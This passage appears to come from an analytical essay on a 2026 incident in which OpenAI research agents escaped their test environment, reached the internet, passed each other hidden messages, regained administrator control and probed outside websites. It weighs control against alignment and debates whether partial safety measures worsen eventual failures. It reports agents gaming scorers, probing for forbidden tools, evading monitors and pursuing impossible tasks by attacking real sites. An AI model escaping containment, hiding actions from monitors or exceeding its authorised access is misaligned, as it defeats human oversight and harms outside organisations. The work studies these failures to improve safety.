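OpenAI's first repair lasted less than two days. On July 5 and 6, it removed a password shared by many research jobs, closed the known weaknesses in the package service and limited the requests agents could make to it. The first attempts to get out through the repaired service failed. By July 8, agents had reached the internet by another route through the same service and found a new way to leave each other messages. This is close to a real-world example of the nearest unblocked strategy. The repair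 blocked particular methods, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a service that could reach the internet.

OpenAI's repairs in late July went further. It stopped the test, removed the package service from the research environment and at first denied agents all outgoing network access. By July 25 it had also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. These measures worked whatever method an agent might try next, but they also halted much of the work. They came too late to stop agents running on a different research model from regaining administrator control on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. So shutting down a misbehaving agent isn't enough if its tools remain where another agent can find them.

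On August 26, OpenAI announced the longer-term changes shown in the table. Responders now had to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The company was still working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responded.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. OpenAI's August report had warned that agents would find and use such errors. The same kind of barrier had failed in July, but for a different reason.

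Detection had improved a great deal. In July, OpenAI stopped the test more than 11 days after agents first regained internet access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports on a lawsuit, filed on November 16, which alleges that in September OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people stopped it. No court has tested the allegation. If it's true, the escape lasted less than a hundredth as long as July's, but the automatic stop that OpenAI had been developing was either missing or ineffective. Two hours may be short enough when the agent is talking to a chatbot, but the agents at Hugging Face had made substantial progress toward wider access within two hours of first running commands there.

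OpenAI then paused training and most internal use of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the company's second pause in three months. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release was a different kind of response from adding another barrier, because OpenAI had judged that the model itself wasn't ready.

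OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, in the offline environments described earlier. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape isolation, reach the live internet and communicate with agents working on other tasks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as having found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

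This search is better than waiting for an accident, because the agents doing it resemble those the barriers have to contain. But it also shows that a redesigned environment still had flaws after the July attack and a month of repairs. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

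The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. It said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though this has not been independently confirmed. On October 20, about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents noticed and found the real one again. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other routes. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report, so the details need some caution.

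OpenAI described July's attack as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Trajectory Labs deliberately set up the first two, so its experiment doesn't show how often they occur together by accident. But people often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and developers train models to persist because customers want it.

### What the public record leaves out

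Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents have occurred. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 but had made only 27 public. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures count different things, and many of the incidents may have been harmless.

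The published cases also leave out the number of attempts that the controls stopped, so they can show how layers fail but not how often. Suppose 80 attempts got past the controls. The failure rate would be less than 1% if the controls stopped another 10,000, but 50% if they stopped only another 80.

The July attack is also weak evidence about OpenAI's full set of safeguards, because some were switched off. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during the test. If that reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would still have misbehaved. That few might not have managed what 1,200 did together, but a single agent found the passwords that started the attack. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has published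 a check of them.

The outside review had limits too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only a short period. The three reviewers spent six days at the company and were not asked to assess the safeguards or the planned repairs. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model's summaries may have been too charitable.

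METR has called for deeper investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and determine whether the planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

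### The case that ordinary precautions were missing

Many security practitioners see the July attack as a failure of basic security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. The facts support this reading well, as they include several problems that are not specific to AI. Many jobs shared one password, a critical service was exposed to the agents it was supposed to help contain, and staff let the test continue after an alarm. On July 19, agents took over a machine that was still running software with a publicly known flaw.

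This reading explains the previously unknown flaws less well. Agents found several in the package service, and a company can't install a fix before one exists. Good practice can still limit what an attacker gains from an unknown flaw, so these flaws don't refute the practitioners' view. It would be strong evidence against that view if agents repeatedly escaped from environments where outside experts had confirmed beforehand that the usual precautions were in place. The September escape isn't evidence of this kind, because a configuration error made it possible.

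### Kapoor and Narayanan's position

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree that OpenAI neglected known protections that they think would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But in an essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that security for AI agents is not yet solved. Controls outside the model will have to improve as agents become more capable, and Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good there than in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies organise safety work, because controls only help if companies use them.

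The July attack probably supports the case for investing in control. If OpenAI had removed the package service two weeks before it did on July 20, it would have closed the main route out and the main message board. The faster detection in September also suggests that investment in control produces results quickly. It is harder to compare control with alignment, because the incidents don't show what the same effort in training would have achieved.

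Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that AI risks develop gradually, because people discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That is a large concession, because warnings help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI let the test continue in June. Their optimism would look misplaced if agents kept escaping despite serious investment in control, or if the first sign of a new ability were a disaster.

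### The case for a failure of alignment

Others think the main problem is that the agents were willing to attack at all. They expect barriers to contain agents less effectively as the agents become more capable, so safety will increasingly depend on what the agents are inclined to do. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI partly agrees and, according to CyberScoop, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

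The best evidence for this reading comes from training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that the research model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for tools it wasn't meant to use. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which reinforced the behaviour. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen, yet the model went on finding others. Anthropic's models have behaved similarly, so one company's training is unlikely to be the only cause.

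However, OpenAI's normal instructions greatly reduced the behaviour, which suggests that the tendency depends heavily on circumstances. The agents also tried to deceive the automatic scorer much more than they tried to deceive human reviewers. Even if alignment did fail, barriers won't necessarily keep getting weaker, because defenders can use the same models to find and close flaws. Developers could test whether barriers are weakening by running each new model against the same isolated environment and publishing how often it gets out, but none has published such a series. If more capable models escaped no more often than their predecessors, that would count against the prediction that barriers will keep weakening, especially if the environment received only ordinary maintenance.

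OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. In July, the agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI's claim that its present monitor would have caught them depends on that openness. If newer models' reasoning reveals less, the monitor, one of the main repairs since July, will lose some of its value just as the models become more capable, as the alignment reading predicts. Network isolation, permissions and automatic shutdown on a security alert would be less affected because they don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

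## Whether partial safety measures can make the eventual failure worse

A safeguard that works only until a model outgrows it may do harm, because it can postpone the first serious failure until the model is powerful enough to cause a much bigger one. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that some safety measures therefore increase the danger from AI. They start by assuming that AI threatens humanity's existence.

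### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall, and when she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher could kill her, so it would be better not to give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

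1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

One can argue that partial safety measures can make the eventual failure worse without knowing exactly how bad a given failure would be. A climber who falls might land on pillows or on spikes, but a fall from higher up is still worse on average.

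The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more capable. Maintenance checklists may have helped bring about larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. This doesn't fit the story of the climber, whose early fall was supposed to do little harm. They even define her failure as a fall that kills her, which would exclude the fall from four feet. If the threshold were much lower, the break-in at Hugging Face might count as the first failure, and developers have carried on since. The argument is convincing only if an early failure is both mild and able to change what happens next.

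### When delaying a failure is worth it

Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the system's power. Without a safety measure, the system is sure to fail at power 2, causing damage of 4. With the measure, any failure happens at power 5 and causes damage of 25. If the system is still sure to fail, the measure increases the damage by 21.

If the measure also gives the system some chance of never failing, the expected harm is 25*p*, where *p* is the chance of failure with the measure. This is less than 4 only if *p* is below 4/25, or 16%. A measure that prevented five failures out of six would leave *p* at about 17%, so it would still do more harm than good.

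The result changes if the damage has a limit. If that limit is 5, the measure is worth taking as long as *p* is below 80%. If it is 4, any reduction in the chance of failure is worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument stops working once a failure would already be as bad as it can get. But they doubt that AI has such a limit, since a system could do worse than kill everyone. The agent in the shared folder can't lose more than the folder contains, so delaying its first mistake does no harm unless the company gives it more folders in the meantime.

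These calculations count only the first failure. Suppose developers carry on after the small failure, and the large one then follows with probability *r*. The expected loss is then 4 + 25*r* without the measure and still 25*p* with it, if the large failure is the last. The measure therefore reduces the expected loss if *p* is below 0.16 + *r*.

| Chance that the large failure follows the small one | The measure pays if the chance of the large failure is below |
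|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 84% | 100% |

The case against safety measures is thus stronger the more people learn from small failures. The aviation industry learned well from failures it could survive, but the makers of the Therac-25 didn't, and OpenAI let its agents' test continue after the June alarm. Setting *r* near zero for AI would be optimistic.

### Whether safety can outpace danger

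Cappelen and colleagues first consider optimism, the reply that safety measures may keep the failure from happening at all. They say that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait means a more powerful system when the next one comes, so the chance of failure has to fall faster than the damage grows. In their example, a measure is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1% when a failure would do 400 units of damage, and below 0.01% when it would do 40,000.

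They see three obstacles to this, one of which they call bottlenecking. Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, which limits how reliable the measure can be. But a single bottleneck limits a whole set of layers only if they all depend on it, much as two of OpenAI's main barriers depended on one package service.

Another obstacle is the perfection barrier, meaning that difficulty can grow faster than the precision required. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't take such precision. The comparison applies well to training, which has to produce the right behaviour in an enormous number of situations. It applies less well to disconnecting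 a network, which takes about as little precision as causing the damage it prevents. But crude controls also stop useful work, so developers want finer ones, which bring back the problem of precision.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if more powerful AI also produces better safety measures, so that safety and danger grow together, chance will sometimes put danger ahead. They call this equilibrium fluctuation and compare it to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both gaining strength. Superman may usually be stronger, but one bad day is enough for a disaster, and the later that day comes, the worse the disaster will be.

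Danger eventually getting ahead of safety is a serious worry if the chance of it happening stays the same with each generation of models, but the total risk can stay small if that chance keeps shrinking fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect the balance between the two to fluctuate, but they don't rule out a growing lead for safety.

### Chalk and handles

The second reply, mitigation, is to accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that mitigation would do much against a catastrophe, for much the same reasons as before. Damage can be much harder to undo than to cause, just as cancelling the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond takes far finer control than throwing it, and deaths cannot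 be undone at all.

Cappelen and colleagues also warn that mitigation could change when failures happen. Spreading failures over a wider range of power levels can raise the expected damage, even if the average power at failure stays the same. In their example, damage is the square of the system's power when it fails. A system that is sure to fail at power 5 causes damage of 25, while one equally likely to fail at power 2 or power 8 causes (4 + 64)/2 = 34 on average. The arithmetic is right, but they give little reason to think mitigation would spread failures out this much. Mitigation also reduces the damage from each failure. If it reduced every loss by a third, the 34 would fall to about 23, below the original 25.

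Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. Like chalk, handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab one as she falls, so a fall from higher up may do less harm.

The same distinction applies to partial controls. Training the folder agent to ask before deleting files is like giving it chalk. The agent makes fewer mistakes, so the company trusts it with more, but the training doesn't reduce the loss when the agent fails to ask. A backup that the agent can't reach is more like a handle, and read-only access, which stops the agent from deleting anything, is like keeping it close to the ground. Many patches are like chalk because they remove a visible failure and leave its cause in place. A handle can also act like chalk. For example, the company might see its good backups as a reason to let the agent send confidential data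 to customers, which no backup can undo.

### Counting the wider effects

The third reply, holism, is that the first failure isn't all that matters. Cappelen and colleagues present it as a challenge to the premise that safety measures raise AI's power at its first failure. But by their own description, holists accept that premise. They deny that a worse first failure has to make the world worse overall.

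One kind of holist thinks people learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, as a climber may learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, which the holist denies. Their better answer is that organisations may be too slow to apply what they learn before AI changes again. But that would also make small early failures less useful, which would weaken the case against safety measures.

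Another kind of holist thinks AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a dangerous gamble, because an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They say they don't have strong views on whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

The hardest case for Cappelen and colleagues involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 15 times as many people, but you should obviously save it anyway. They agree, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will come whether or not smaller accidents are prevented, since a superintelligent system might ignore people as people ignore ants. They also argue that preventing those accidents could bring the catastrophe closer, because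 AI that seems safe attracts more money. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

### Halting development

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had missed the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky are asking for, which is to pause or halt development. A halt doesn't make AI more powerful at its first failure, so the argument that partial safety measures make the eventual failure worse gives no reason to oppose it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines safety work as all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which clearly includes a halt.

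The objection is right, but Cappelen and colleagues might not mind it much. They say their argument could support banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. Their conclusion is about measures that let development continue.

By contrast, if a developer pauses for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in 2026, and then resumes where it left off, the first failure may come later but at the same level of power. The pause helps only if the developer uses the time to make the system safer, which again raises the question of whether partial safety measures make the eventual failure worse.

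Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. In the example, the argument fails once a measure brings the chance of failure below 16%. One reader asked whether they were simply assuming their conclusion. That isn't quite fair, because even certain failure wouldn't count against safety measures without their other premises.

### Whether safety measures lead to more powerful systems

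The argument also needs evidence that partial measures lead developers to build or release more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues offer no measurements of this. Sterri and Skjelbred give some support in *Automation and Its Discontents*, where they point out that training on human feedback, a standard safety technique, arguably made AI reliable enough to succeed commercially.

OpenAI's decisions support the same conclusion. Its framework ties releases to adequate safeguards, so better safeguards lead directly to the release of more powerful models. If a new control had kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope, OpenAI would probably have released the model instead of shelving it.

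On the other hand, a reader in the same LessWrong discussion said that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they don't know of any promising alignment methods. If that is right, developers will continue without partial safety measures, and withholding those measures will only make failure more likely. Neither OpenAI in July nor xAI after Grok's Hitler episode waited long before continuing. So missing safeguards stop only some projects.

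Whether a safety measure helps depends heavily on how much it raises the system's power at failure. If power rises only from 2 to 2.2, the harm from failure rises from 4 to 4.84. The measure then reduces expected harm if it brings the chance of failure below about 83%, which is much easier than bringing it below 16%. To estimate the effect, researchers could compare similar companies before and after they adopt a safeguard and see whether they give their agents wider access or less supervision. Without such evidence, it is plausible that safety measures speed up AI somewhat, but there is little reason to think that this generally outweighs their benefits.

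### Safety over thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI in the long run. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Of the four, the last, which they call oversight, depends most on the kinds of controls discussed here.

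Oversight would have to keep working for a few thousand years, so even small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, independently of other years, humanity has about a 5% chance of surviving for 3,000 years. To have a 90% chance, it would need to keep the annual risk below about one in 28,000. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that fallible people and switches can be that reliable for that long.

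This argument is persuasive largely because it covers such a long period. Over ten years, an annual risk of one in 1,000 adds up to only 1%. The risk also may not stay constant, because people could replace today's controls with much better ones long before the 3,000 years are up.

But *AI Survival Stories* also gives a reason why the risk might not fall. As long as systems stay safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. Giving up a little control may make systems much more powerful, and developers could eventually find this too tempting to resist. They would then use each improvement in safety to build more capable systems. This argument repeats the premise about more powerful systems, and it also has no measurements to support it.

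Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict between AI and people needn't end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power but don't usually wipe each other out. An AI system could also want some power without wanting as much as possible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answer that countries keep the peace partly because they can hurt each other, which people may not be able to do to a much more powerful AI. But they also say their challenges lower the chance that alignment succeeds without proving that it will fail. That isn't enough for the argument about the climber, which assumes that failure is certain.

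Leonard Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high. For example, well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones. If each of the four possibilities has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the previous ones fail, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. Adding a fifth with the same chance halves it to about 3.1%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the addition and agree that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt that the bound is far too high.

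### Whether to let accidents happen

*AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further research in time.

An accident can have this effect only if it is big enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, AI is clearly to blame, and it is hard to dismiss as something a small change would have prevented. Patches make that last condition harder to meet, because each one suggests that the developer has dealt with the problem. Even large harms often don't lead to bans. In the published version, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that cars kill over a million people a year, yet they keep getting bigger.

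Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to let people suffer serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also point out that a deceptive system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, so there might be no warning. Vredenburgh adds that some risks build up unnoticed. Before a financial crisis, for instance, banks can become steadily more fragile while still getting through every small shock. She argues too that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident may be treating the victims merely as a means.

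Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to push hard for a ban when an accident happens, not to cause one. They also accept that preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and that its victims count too. They suggest that a near miss could be enough to bring about a ban. If so, the safety measure that saves the city could also provide the warning, as long as it records what it stopped and the developer tells people outside the company.
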